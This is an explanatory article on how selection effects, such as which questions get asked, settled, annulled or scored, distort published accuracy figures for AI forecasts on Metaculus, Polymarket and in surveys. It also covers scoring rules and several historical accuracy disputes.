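# Selection effects in which AI forecasting questions get asked, resolved or annulled

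## How an AI forecasting question is asked, settled and scored

A forecasting question asks for the probability of a future event, or for a probability distribution over a future number or date. Online platforms collect answers to thousands of such questions. Many concern artificial intelligence, such as when a company will announce a model, how well a system will do on a benchmark, or whether a legislature will pass a law. Once the outcome is known, the platform scores the forecasts, and the average score measures the forecasters' accuracy. But the average covers only questions that somebody asked, that have since been settled, and that the platform did not annul. It overstates the forecasters' accuracy if those questions were easier to forecast than the others, and understates it if they were harder. Statisticians call this distortion a selection effect.

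### From proposal to resolution

The forecasting platform Metaculus has a long public record of AI questions. Its staff write many of them, but any logged-in user can propose one. For example, a user called H559 wrote *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?*, which opened on 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4.

Before a question opens it has to get past volunteer moderators, who typically take a week or two and who publish it, send it back with comments or reject it. Under Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, a question fails if an administrator would need more than about 15 minutes to resolve it, unless it is important enough to justify the work. It should also pass a "clairvoyance test": could someone who sees the future say definitively whether the criteria came true? One of the examples that struggle is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human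 creators?", since it is unclear how anyone would tell one type of AI goal from another. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* adds absolute dates, fallback sources, and a warning against criteria that hang on somebody saying particular words. (A question about when OpenAI will announce something called GPT-5 sits near the edge of that last rule. Presumably it passed because a product name is a well-defined term.)

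Each question has an open date, a close date after which nobody can change a forecast, and a listed resolution date, which is often a guess. *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad in Informatics* (qumeric, 2022) had a close date of 31 December 2079 but resolved on 3 February 2025. The useful date for measuring accuracy is the scheduled resolution date, which is the latest date by which the question's terms settle it. A forecast's horizon is the time from the forecast to that date.

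While H559's question was open, 1,229 people forecast on it. Metaculus combines such forecasts into the Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. OpenAI announced GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, about nine months before the listed close, and the question resolved to that date. The final Community Prediction had a median of 14 August. Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question, which means deciding how it came out. They can also void a question, which means closing it without a score. They label a void question ambiguous if what happened is unclear, and annulled if the facts are clear but the question's wording or assumptions failed.

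Forecasters answered H559 with a date. They answer a binary question with Yes or No, as in Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025), which had 393 forecasters and resolved Yes. A numeric question needs a quantity. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was about a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. Its 15 forecasters had a median of 65.7% and put half of their probability between 52% and 78.5%.

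Prediction markets instead use the price of shares in an outcome as the forecast. Traders buy these shares, with real or virtual money, when they think the price understates the outcome's chances. These markets also settle questions differently. On Polymarket, a large real-money market, a participant proposes the outcome and others can dispute it. Polymarket Guide's *Guidelines* advise against being first to propose in a market with many outcomes.

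### How the scores work

The most common measure for binary questions is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. In the second half of 2025, the Community Prediction was 14% on Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* The answer was No, so that forecast scored 0.14² = 0.0196. If the answer had been Yes, it would have scored 0.86² ≈ 0.74.

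The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Higher scores are better, and zero is perfect. The same 14% forecast scores ln 0.86 = −0.15 if the event doesn't happen. The logarithmic score differs most from the Brier score at extreme probabilities. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, moving a forecast from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right, but lowers it from −4.6 to −6.9 if the forecaster is wrong. For numbers and dates, Metaculus takes the logarithm of the probability density at the true value.

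Both rules are proper, meaning forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. A score equal to the probability placed on the correct answer would not be proper, because someone asked whether a fair die will show a six would do better on average by saying 5% than by saying the true 17%.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to whole distributions. Rescale the question's range to run from 0 to 1, let F(x) be the forecast probability that the answer is at or below x, and let o be the answer:

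CRPS = ∫₀¹ (F(x) − 1{o ≤ x})² dx

The term 1{o ≤ x} equals 1 if the answer is at or below x and 0 otherwise, so the integral averages the Brier scores of every question of the form "will the answer be at most x?". A forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the range scores 0.083 if the answer lands in the middle and 0.333 if it lands at either end. In an analysis for Metaculus, Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred found that an even spread would have scored 0.172 on the platform's 88 resolved continuous AI questions. Answering 50% to every binary question gives a Brier score of 0.25. A CRPS therefore tends to be lower than a Brier score even for forecasters who know nothing, so the gap between the two isn't evidence of skill.

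Forecasts are well calibrated if their probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should occur. Calibration alone can mislead. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope and is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred does. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. This forecaster knows more but looks worse calibrated, because one in five of the front-runners wins rather than one in ten. The Brier score correctly rates the second forecaster as better, but only slightly, with 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the first.

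Metaculus publishes two scores derived from the logarithmic one. The Baseline score compares a forecast with giving every outcome the same probability, which earns 0. The Peer score compares it with everyone else's forecasts on the same question. Both are averaged over the time the question was due to stay open, and if it resolves early, the remaining days count as zero to keep the rule proper. On H559's question, the Community Prediction earned a Baseline score of 7.0 and a Peer score of 59.2, so it did only a little better than a flat distribution but far better than the typical forecaster. Its final median was one week off the truth, but this barely raised the Baseline score because the average also includes more than two years of earlier forecasts, and 280 of the 1,156 days between opening and listed close came after the answer was known and so counted as zero.

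An accuracy figure therefore needs to come with the time of the forecast it scores. The forecast on the binary GPT-5 question was 99.9% by the end, which gives a Brier score of 0.000001. That score is almost no evidence of what forecasters knew when the question opened.

### What a perfect forecaster scores

Suppose an event has probability b, given everything anyone could reasonably know at the time, and a forecaster says exactly b. With probability b the event happens and the score is (1−b)². With probability 1−b it does not, and the score is b². The expected Brier score is

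b(1−b)² + (1−b)b² = b(1−b).

The expected score b(1−b) is 0.25 at b = 0.5, 0.09 at b = 0.9 and 0.0475 at b = 0.05. Saying p instead of b adds (p−b)² to the expected score. Only this added term measures a mistake. The b(1−b) term comes from the question, and a forecaster can remove it only by finding new information.

The average score over a set of questions depends heavily on which questions it contains. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions at 50% and 50 about rare events at 5%. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the 50% questions averages 0.125. Another has no special knowledge of the rare events but lowers the average score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15. This forecaster averages about 0.10 overall, which looks better.

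Mühlbacher, Scoblic and Aldred used the same curve to answer a claim that Metaculus was "near chance" on AI. The Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.207 on 64 resolved binary AI questions. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster does worse than that, on average, on questions whose true probability lies between 30% and 70%. In their simulation of those 64 questions, a perfectly calibrated Community Prediction would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. This is a sound reply to the claim, but it also implies that the same forecasters would have scored much better if the platform had asked more questions with obvious answers.

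### Five filters and one identity

Five filters, acting in this order, determine which of the questions people might have asked about AI contribute to a published figure.

1. **Asked.** Somebody has to write the question and a moderator has to accept it. Markets and Metaculus hold "only a small sample of general-interest questions", as Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts it.
2. **Due.** A question about 2040 has no place yet in an accuracy figure, unless the event comes early.
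3. **Settled.** Someone has to look up the answer and record it, and questions can wait for this after the date has passed.
4. **Not void.** RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023), in *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1*, of several years, saw the 2024 part resolve No and the 2025 part Yes, while administrators annulled the 2026 part. Two of those three can enter an average.
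5. **Still meaning what it meant.** AI changes fast enough that a question can resolve exactly as written and no longer measure what its author cared about. Such a question usually does get a score, so an analyst has to decide whether to count it.

One identity covers all five. Let S be the score that the forecast on a question earns, or would earn if the question came to a clean answer. Let R = 1 if the question enters the published figure and R = 0 if it does not. By the definition of covariance,

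Cov(S,R) = E[SR] − E[S]·E[R].

Since R is only ever 0 or 1, E[R] = P(R=1) and E[SR] = E[S | R=1]·P(R=1). Put these in and divide by P(R=1):

**E[S | R=1] − E[S] = Cov(S,R) / P(R=1)**

The left side is the error, which is the published average minus the average over all questions. It is zero when a question's chance of being included is uncorrelated with its score, however many questions are missing. Lower Brier scores are better, so with a Brier score a negative covariance means that well-forecast questions are included more often and the published average looks too good.

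Some invented numbers show the size this can reach.

| | Questions | Average Brier score | Scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60 | 0.10 | 54 |
| Hard | 40 | 0.30 | 10 |

Over all 100 questions, the average score is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.18. If the scored questions in each row are typical of their row, the published average is (54 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.30) / 64 = 0.131, which is lower even though nobody forecast any better. In the identity, Cov(S,R) = 0.084 − 0.18 × 0.64 = −0.0312, and dividing by 0.64 gives −0.049, the difference between the published average and the average over all questions.

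Survey statisticians know this result in another form, from Meng's (2018) *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) gives the error of a sample average as ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ, where ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and the quantity of interest, f is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the population's standard deviation. For the table above, ρ is −0.66 and the product is again −0.049. A random sample of roughly f / ((1−f)ρ²) questions would do equally well, according to *Six Statistical Senses* (2022). Here that is about four questions, so a standard error computed as if all 64 scored questions had been drawn at random would understate the error in the overall average.

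### Selection on what was known, and selection on the outcome

Whether an analyst can correct the error depends on what R depends on, which in the table is difficulty. If the analyst could have sorted the questions into easy and hard on the day they opened (for example, by topic, horizon or how close the first forecasts were to 50%), weighting corrects the error. Each scored easy question counts as 60/54 = 1.11 questions and each scored hard one as 40/10 = 4, which returns the weighted average to 0.18. This works only if every group has some scored questions and they resemble the unscored ones in that group. Weighting also reduces precision, since ten hard questions now carry 40% of the weight.

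Selection on the outcome is worse. Suppose 100 questions look identical when they open, all get a forecast of 20%, and the forecast is right, so 20 events happen and 80 do not. Each Yes scores 0.64 and each No 0.04, for an average of 0.16. Now suppose the published average includes every Yes but only half of the Nos. Metaculus warns of a similar problem with questions that have no clear mechanism for resolving No, where the only realistic results are Yes or annulment. The published average becomes (20 × 0.64 + 40 × 0.04) / 60 = 0.24, and events given 20% seem to happen 33% of the time, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster appears to have given probabilities that were far too low. The same filter would improve the average score for equally well-calibrated forecasts of 80%, from 0.16 to 0.107.

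The missing questions here do not differ from the scored ones in anything recorded at opening, so weighting by topic or horizon does not change the 0.24. Doubling the weight of each No would fix it, but the analyst would need to know that half the Nos are missing, and the record lacks those outcomes. Surveys have the same problem when willingness to answer depends on the answer. *Statistical Inference with Nonignorable Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2024) handles it by assuming one formula for how participation depends on the answer and another for the answers among participants, and the estimate is only as good as those assumptions. An analyst also cannot borrow the size of a correction from elsewhere, because it varies between questions. Lafférs (2026), in *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*, found it substantial for a few attitude questions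 in an American election survey and negligible for most.

Forecasting has one advantage over a survey because many of the missing answers become available later. An analyst can define a cohort as all questions opened in a given period, regardless of what happened to them, and wait until the last scheduled resolution date has passed. The only outcomes still missing will then be those of void questions and questions that administrators have not yet settled.

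## Finding out which questions an accuracy figure counts

An analyst can't correct a published accuracy figure without knowing which questions went into it. A 2023 dispute over Metaculus' AI record shows how hard it can be to find out. The numbers in that dispute are now out of date, but newer records raise the same problems.

### Two scores for one platform

In March, Vasco Grilo (2023) reported two Brier scores from the platform's public track record page in *Exploring Metaculus' community predictions*. The Community Prediction averaged 0.126 on all topics but 0.237 in the category "artificial intelligence", a score Grilo called close to random. At the end of May, Metaculus (2023) replied with an analysis of every resolved question that had at least one of four tags: three near-identical labels for AI as a branch of computing, and one for a series of questions on AI progress. This gave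 the 64 binary questions mentioned earlier, whose Brier scores averaged 0.207.

With tags this similar, one AI question can easily carry a tag that another lacks. Grilo had warned that other categories also held AI questions. Metaculus said the 0.237 came from "only a small subset" of them, but it wasn't that small. The track record page listed 46 questions in the category when scoring forecasts at resolution, and Grilo's own download had 33 with a Brier score. If the 0.237 covered 46 of the 64 questions, the other 18 must have averaged

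(64 × 0.207 − 46 × 0.237) / 18 = 0.130.

If it covered only 33, the other 31 averaged 0.175. Either way, the questions outside the narrow category had much better scores.

The tags may not explain the whole gap. In its reply, Metaculus weighted each forecast by how long it stood, whereas Grilo understood the track record page to weight every forecast equally. Equal weighting gives more influence to periods when many forecasts were made. A few questions may also have resolved between March and May.

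Metaculus also had a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to people with good records and moved the result toward 0% or 100%. It scored 0.168 in Grilo's category and 0.182 on the wider list of 64 questions, so the change of list worsened its score while improving the other aggregate's. On 88 continuous questions, the simpler Community Prediction scored better, with a CRPS of 0.096 against 0.103, and a flat distribution scored 0.172. Metaculus deprecated the weighted aggregate in November 2024, so its scores are little evidence of how accurate the forecast that visitors see today is.

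An accuracy figure can also include or leave out question groups, which put several related questions on one page. Grilo's download left them out and gave an average of 0.151 for all topics, compared with 0.126 on the track record page. Grilo thought the missing groups were the main reason for this difference, which is nearly as large as the one the two sides were arguing about.

### Was the record "near chance"?

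Grilo compared 0.237 with 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time. Metaculus objected that random guessing does worse, since someone who picks probabilities evenly between 0 and 1 scores 0.333 on average. Over 64 questions, the standard error of that average is 0.037. A score of 0.207 is about 3.4 standard errors below 0.333, so the forecasters weren't guessing at random.

But 50% is an easy baseline to beat if most questions resolve No. Grilo also tried a harder baseline, the share of binary questions in the AI category that had resolved Yes, which was 36.5%. Forecasting 36.5% on every question would have scored 0.365 × 0.635 = 0.232, slightly better than the Community Prediction. Nobody could have known that percentage in advance, though an experienced forecaster might have guessed something near it. Metaculus used only the 50% baseline for its longer list of 64 questions, where forecasting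 the true frequency on every question would have beaten 0.207 if 18 or fewer had resolved Yes.

Metaculus's main defence was the simulation of a perfectly calibrated crowd described earlier. It treated each question's average Community Prediction as the true probability and drew the 64 outcomes independently, many times. The simulation shows that calibrated forecasters could easily have scored 0.207, but a crowd whose probabilities are too high can pass the same test, so the result doesn't establish that these forecasters were calibrated.

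Suppose forecasters say 40% about events that happen 25% of the time. Their average score is 0.25 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.16 = 0.21. If the events had happened 40% of the time, their average would have been 0.24. The miscalibrated forecasters get the better (lower) score because fewer events resolve Yes, and a 40% forecast scores worse on a Yes than on a No.

Something like this had already happened on Metaculus. In July 2021 the forecaster Charles Dillon, whose work Metaculus cited in its reply, examined 41 resolved binary questions about whether some AI development would occur by a given date. The Community Prediction scored 0.2027, very close to the 0.2032 expected from a calibrated crowd. But its probabilities implied about 17.5 developments, and only 11 occurred. Dillon put the chance of 11 or fewer at 2.5% if the questions were independent. They probably weren't, since one burst of progress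 can settle several AI questions at once, so the shortfall is less surprising. The same dependence would widen the spread of scores in Metaculus' simulation.

Metaculus was right that 0.207 is a respectable score on hard questions. But Grilo's comparison with the base rate is more useful to a reader deciding whether to consult the forecasts at all. In that comparison, which covered a few dozen questions, the forecasts and the base rate scored about the same.

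### The moment at which the forecast is taken

Both 0.237 and 0.207 are averages over the time a question was open. The track record page instead scored forecasts at resolution unless the visitor changed a setting. One of Grilo's readers was puzzled to find 0.092 for all topics rather than 0.126, but the two figures differed only because of that setting.

A hypothetical question shows how much the choice can change a score. It is open for 100 days and resolves Yes. The crowd's forecast is 40% for the first 20 days, 50% for the next 40, 80% for the next 30, and 98% for the last 10.

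| Forecast scored | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| At opening | 40% | 0.36 |
| A quarter of the way through | 50% | 0.25 |
| At close | 98% | 0.0004 |
| Averaged over time | | 0.184 |

The last row is 0.2 × 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.0004. In general, if P(t) is the forecast standing at time t, o is the outcome, t₀ is the time of the first forecast and t₁ is the close, the averaged score is

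(1 / (t₁ − t₀)) ∫ (P(t) − o)² dt, taken from t₀ to t₁.

Very early forecasts come from few people, and Metaculus hides the Community Prediction for a while after a question opens so that the first forecasters don't sway the rest. The moment the prediction appears is a sensible choice for an "opening" score, and Metaculus uses it by default for its spot scores, which score the forecast at a single moment.

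Dillon took the forecast a quarter of the way from opening to close, to avoid the final stretch when the answer is obvious. At that point, the median question in one part of the sample had only 12 forecasts. The method also depends on the listed close date. The informatics olympiad question has a listed close date in 2079, so its quarter mark falls around 2036, more than a decade after the question resolved.

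Averaging scores over time is tricky when a question resolves early. Metaculus counts the remaining days as zero, which works for its own scores. But zero is a perfect Brier score, so using the same rule in a Brier average would reward forecasters for days when the answer was already known.

It is also possible to count back from the resolution date. Grilo gave these figures for the AI category:

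| Time before resolution | Questions | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 |

The Community Prediction seems to get worse with distance, as one would expect. The weighted aggregate seems to get better, and it is hard to believe that forecasters knew more a year ahead than on the last day. The likelier explanation is that the rows cover different questions. Only 13 of the 46 had a forecast a year before they resolved, and those 13 may have suited the weighted aggregate. To isolate the effect of time, an analyst should score the same 13 questions in every row. (These distances also run back from the actual resolution, which nobody knew at the time, so they aren't horizons in the sense used here.)

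Even a short survey can mix forecasts made with very different information. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* describes a survey that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Partway through, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the highest known score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasting 40% was impressive in early December, but by January it meant expecting the score to rise by two thirds in a year.

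### Questions nobody has settled

Dillon's study also ran into overdue questions, which were still open after their scheduled resolution date. It began with 259 AI questions and could use 64 that had resolved: the 41 binary ones, 16 numeric and 7 about dates. (Metaculus' 2023 list of binary questions also had 64, by coincidence.) Someone who had written many of the unresolved questions then got in touch and promised to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within a few weeks, but this had not happened eighteen months later.

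Forty more questions would have enlarged Dillon's sample by more than half. If all forty had been binary and had averaged 0.15, the score on 81 questions would have been 0.177 rather than 0.203. If they had averaged 0.30, it would have been 0.251, no better than answering 50% to every question.

Most overdue questions may be Nos, because companies announce the milestones they reach, while nobody announces that a benchmark record hasn't changed. If so, Dillon's forecasters, who already expected too much, would look worse on this count once the missing answers came in. But Dillon also found an overdue question whose answer may be Yes. The crowd had given the event at least a 75% chance of happening by then, and commenters thought it had happened, but the question was still open.

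With 40 questions, an auditor can feasibly look up the answers without waiting for the platform, then report the average with and without those questions. The auditor should take each date from the question's terms, since the listed date could put the question in the wrong group. Users can also ask Metaculus administrators to resolve a late question, but at most once a week per question.

### What newer records count

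The AI Digest survey is unusually easy to audit because its list of questions was short and fixed. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, it had five questions on benchmarks, four on the risk levels OpenAI assigns to its models, one on revenue and one on public concern, all about the end of 2025. The survey had 421 respondents, who could skip any question. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports outcomes for ten of the eleven questions. The remaining question, on whether the risk level for persuasion would rise, was not resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

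That one gap matters if someone wants a Brier score. The median forecasts on the other three risk questions were 60%, 30% and 65%, and all three resolved Yes, for an average of 0.258. The median for persuasion was 40%. A No would have brought the average down to 0.233 and a Yes would have raised it to 0.283, so the missing answer decides whether the group beat a coin flip. (With four questions, nobody should care very much.)

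Settled answers can change too. After Epoch AI published its results, the final score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, went from 66.3% to 72.6%. The median forecast had been 60%, so its error doubled. Auditors should therefore record when they copied the outcomes.

Most long-range questions are still open. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put 172 questions to 169 domain experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*, 38 of the questions had known outcomes by 2025, and the next group is due to resolve in 2030. The 38 cover climate technology and weapons as well as AI. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%,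 and domain experts 24.6%.

One of those four asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and it has an answer because AI systems reached that level in July 2025. If they had not, the question would presumably still be open. Without that question, the averages are 12.2% and 30.0%, so the forecasters still underestimated progress, but by less.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, lists 78 predictions of its own. Its graders have marked 69 of them, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, for a strict hit rate of 48%. If the other nine all fail, the rate falls to 42%, and if they all succeed, it rises to 54%. These rates count safe and daring predictions equally, so they don't provide a Brier score.

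Large general records are harder to use. *FutureEval Spring Results*, from a 2026 Metaculus comparison of people and bots, covers questions in more than a dozen categories, so the overall score isn't a score for AI questions alone. Some questions are also hard to categorize. One was whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May 2026, which is as much about government as about AI.

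*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) sorts Polymarket markets by matching patterns in their titles. Technology launches fall under "Other", a category that also includes celebrity events and makes up 42.5% of all the platform's markets. The dataset contains only resolved contracts, so nobody can use it to count the questions that are overdue or void.

### The table to fill in

For any cohort, the number of questions asked should equal the sum of those not yet due, overdue, void and scored. If it doesn't, some questions are missing or counted twice. The auditor should count each member of a question group separately and search under every tag that might hold AI questions. Counting is simpler when a client has commissioned a fixed set of questions, as Open Philanthropy did for the tournament reviewed in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023).

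Questions that resolved before their scheduled date need a separate count within the scored row. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, found that 35 of 2,018 resolved binary questions on Metaculus in August 2024 had scheduled dates that were still in the future. Metaculus adjusts its public track record for such cases, so an auditor who counts every resolved question may get a different total from the platform's.

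The table below is complete for the 2025 survey. Metaculus' May 2023 reply fills only the last row. The 2026 edition, announced in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, belongs under "not yet due" until the year ends.

| | What to count | 2025 survey | May 2023 reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked | Every question opened in the period | 11 | not given |
| Not yet due | Unresolved, with the scheduled resolution date still ahead | 0 | not given |
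| Overdue | Unresolved, with the scheduled resolution date past | 0 | not given |
| Void | Closed without a score | 1 | not given |
| Scored | Resolved and included in the figure, with early resolutions also counted separately | 10 | 152 (64 binary, 88 continuous) |

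## Judging which questions were asked

An analyst needs to know what the questions were about as well as how many were asked. Two platforms could each ask 100 questions about AI, one mostly on benchmark scores and the other mostly on new laws, and their accuracy figures would measure different abilities. This filter is harder to measure than the others because nobody has a list of every question that could have been asked. But an analyst can read the rules that question writers follow, sort the questions by subject, and check whether forecasters did better on some subjects than on others.

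### Why writers choose published numbers

Someone who wants to ask whether AI systems will become much more capable in the next year looks for a number that somebody already publishes, because forecasters would argue about what "much more capable" means. Metaculus recommends numerical data that a reliable public source updates regularly. Benchmark scores, counts of papers on a preprint server, the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers, and share prices all fit. An administrator can usually look these up well within the 15 minutes the rules allow.

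Other organizers give similar advice. *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, a call for questions about 2026, recommends asking about Congress's approval rating rather than whether Congress will do a good job, and preferably naming the tracker that will settle the question. *Best practices for question writing* warns against AI terms with many meanings, such as "AGI" and "hardcoded knowledge". In *Future Indices*, CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, extends the approach to whole scenarios. It describes ways that US-China tensions and the AI industry might develop, breaks each scenario into near-term predictors, and asks a crowd to forecast metrics for those predictors.

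This makes questions easier to settle, but a published number may not measure what the question writer cared about. A benchmark record may stand because nobody tested the newest model. In the 2025 AI Digest survey, the final score on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if someone had evaluated them. Forecasters on such a question have to predict what evaluators will do as well as what the models can do.

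Moderators then select from the submitted questions. Metaculus gets many good submissions and tries to approve only as many as its forecasters can give proper attention. AI is one of its priority subjects, which should help AI questions get approved. But Metaculus generally rejects questions that could reward someone for causing harm or spread dangerous information. Those rules are sensible, but they probably exclude more questions about AI-assisted attacks than about benchmarks.

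### Subjects that platforms neglect

One way to look for missing subjects is to ask experts what they would want to know. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the risk that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They asked which earlier events would change the interviewees' estimates, then compared the resulting questions with AI questions on existing platforms:

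| Subject | Questions from interviews | Platform questions |
|---|---|---|
| Faster AI progress | 36% | 48% |
| Society, politics and the economy | 24% | 33% |
| Alignment (whether AI does what its developers intend) | 20% | 12% |
| Concrete harms from AI | 20% | 7% |

Questions about concrete harms made up nearly three times as large a share of the interview questions. One asked whether by 2030 AI systems would keep large numbers of people from voting, moving freely or using their money. Resolving it could take much more work than looking up a benchmark score.

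The researchers also had eight superforecasters estimate how much each question's answer would change their forecast of extinction. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular platform questions. This ratio probably overstates the interview questions' advantage. The researchers compared only 13 of the 75 interview questions, chosen partly because the same superforecasters had found them informative in a quick first round, while they chose the platform questions mainly for popularity.

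The subject shares avoid that problem, but they depend on who was interviewed. Thirteen of the 21 experts put the risk of extinction above 10%, so it isn't surprising that they wanted more questions about harm. A company planning its AI budget might reasonably want fewer of them.

Leaving out questions about harms can make a platform's Brier score worse, because many of these events are unlikely and forecasts on them tend to earn good scores. But a platform would need very many such questions to show whether forecasters can tell a 5% risk from a 1% risk.

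### The AI Progress Tournament

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, commissioned a set of AI forecasts from Metaculus in 2019. The resulting AI Progress Tournament had 111 questions, which looked between six months and more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved unambiguously. Prieto, who analyzed the results for Open Philanthropy, sorted the questions into four categories:

- **Benchmarks:** the best results on machine learning tests.
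- **Compute:** measures such as the best performance per dollar of a graphics chip, or the total power of the TOP500 supercomputers.
- **Publications:** the number of new preprints in a branch of machine learning.
- **Economics:** measures such as the market value of technology companies.

To look for bias, Prieto found where each true value fell in the forecast distribution. If forecasters gave a 65% chance that a benchmark score would be below 80, and the score was 80, the true value was at the 65th percentile. Prieto reversed the scale for measures where lower numbers mean faster progress, so that a high percentile always meant that forecasters had underestimated progress. If forecasts are calibrated, the percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100.

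Prieto found no evidence that forecasters were biased in either direction across the whole tournament, but the results differed by category. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated both compute and the number of publications. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but that difference could have been chance.

The overall result is weak evidence of good forecasting, even apart from the categories. Prieto used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed percentiles and an even spread. With 69 independent questions, the test rejects an even spread at the usual 5% level only if that gap reaches about 16 percentage points. Prieto also noted that when forecasters expected too much, the truth was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. With calibrated forecasts, it would fall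 between the 10th and the 50th four times as often as below the 10th. So some of the distributions were probably much too narrow, even if the errors in each direction roughly cancelled out.

Accuracy was poor by Metaculus's standards. The average log score was 0.701 when questions closed, compared with 2.17 for all resolved continuous questions on the site. A flat distribution scores zero, and about 70% of the tournament forecasts scored above that. These scores are for the weighted Metaculus Prediction, which the site has since dropped. Prieto suggested that the questions might have been harder than usual, or that forecasters put less effort into them despite the prize money. Neither the number of forecasters nor the time from close to resolution made a detectable difference to accuracy.

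Another possible explanation is the range that the writer gave each question. Suppose the range has width W, and a forecaster spreads probability evenly over a narrower interval of width w that contains the answer. The forecaster's density there is W/w times that of the flat distribution, so the score is

ln(W/w).

If the writer doubles the range and the forecaster doesn't change the interval, the score rises by ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which is almost the tournament's entire average. With natural logarithms, ranges a little over four times as wide, relative to the forecasters' uncertainty, would account for the difference between 0.701 and 2.17. Metaculus tells writers not to make ranges wider than necessary, but they still have to guess how wide that is. Analysts comparing two sets of continuous questions should therefore check their ranges first.

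Scores can also differ a lot between two sets of AI questions on the same site. An earlier Metaculus tournament, run in late 2019 and early 2020, averaged 1.766 on its 11 resolved continuous questions. Its forecasters were top Metaculus users and AI safety experts, so either the people or the questions could explain the better score.

Prieto doubted that the measures other than test scores tracked AI progress well, and so hesitated to conclude that AI was improving quickly on tests while its wider effects lagged behind. Most TOP500 supercomputers run numerical simulations, and some of the fastest had no graphics chips. The number of new preprints over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. Most of the questions also came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

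### How the mix of questions decides the verdict

The tournament's overall lack of bias depends on how many questions of each category it contained. Suppose that true values fall on average at the 65th percentile of the forecasts for benchmarks, and at the 40th percentile for everything else. If a share w of the questions is about benchmarks, the overall average is

65w + 40(1 − w) = 40 + 25w.

If 40% of the questions are about benchmarks, this comes to exactly 50, and forecasters look unbiased. At 80% it comes to 60, and they appear to underestimate AI progress. At 10% it comes to 42.5, and they appear to overestimate it. Commissioning more benchmark questions therefore changes the verdict, even though the forecasters are equally good in all three cases.

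Reporting each category separately avoids this problem. It also lets readers weight the categories to suit their own purposes, as long as each category has enough questions and errors within it stay similar over time. Forecasters have fairly consistently underestimated progress on benchmarks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes contests run by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, in which both AI experts and superforecasters did so. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave a 9.3% probability to the result that AI achieved on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and domain experts gave it 21.4%, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups also underestimated progress on two language benchmarks.

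In Steinhardt's contests, the size of the error also depended on who was forecasting. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt's own forecasts were the best calibrated, while superforecasters on another platform, Hypermind, made the largest underestimates. Machine learning researchers improved in the second year, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

Forecasts in the 2025 AI Digest survey had smaller errors on benchmarks. The median forecast for RE-Bench was 1.1, and the result was 1.13. Forecasters underestimated the best model's score on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench (62% forecast, 82% actual) and overestimated it on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified (88% forecast, 80.9% actual). These respondents expected unusually fast AI progress, so their results don't show that forecasters in general have fixed the earlier problem.

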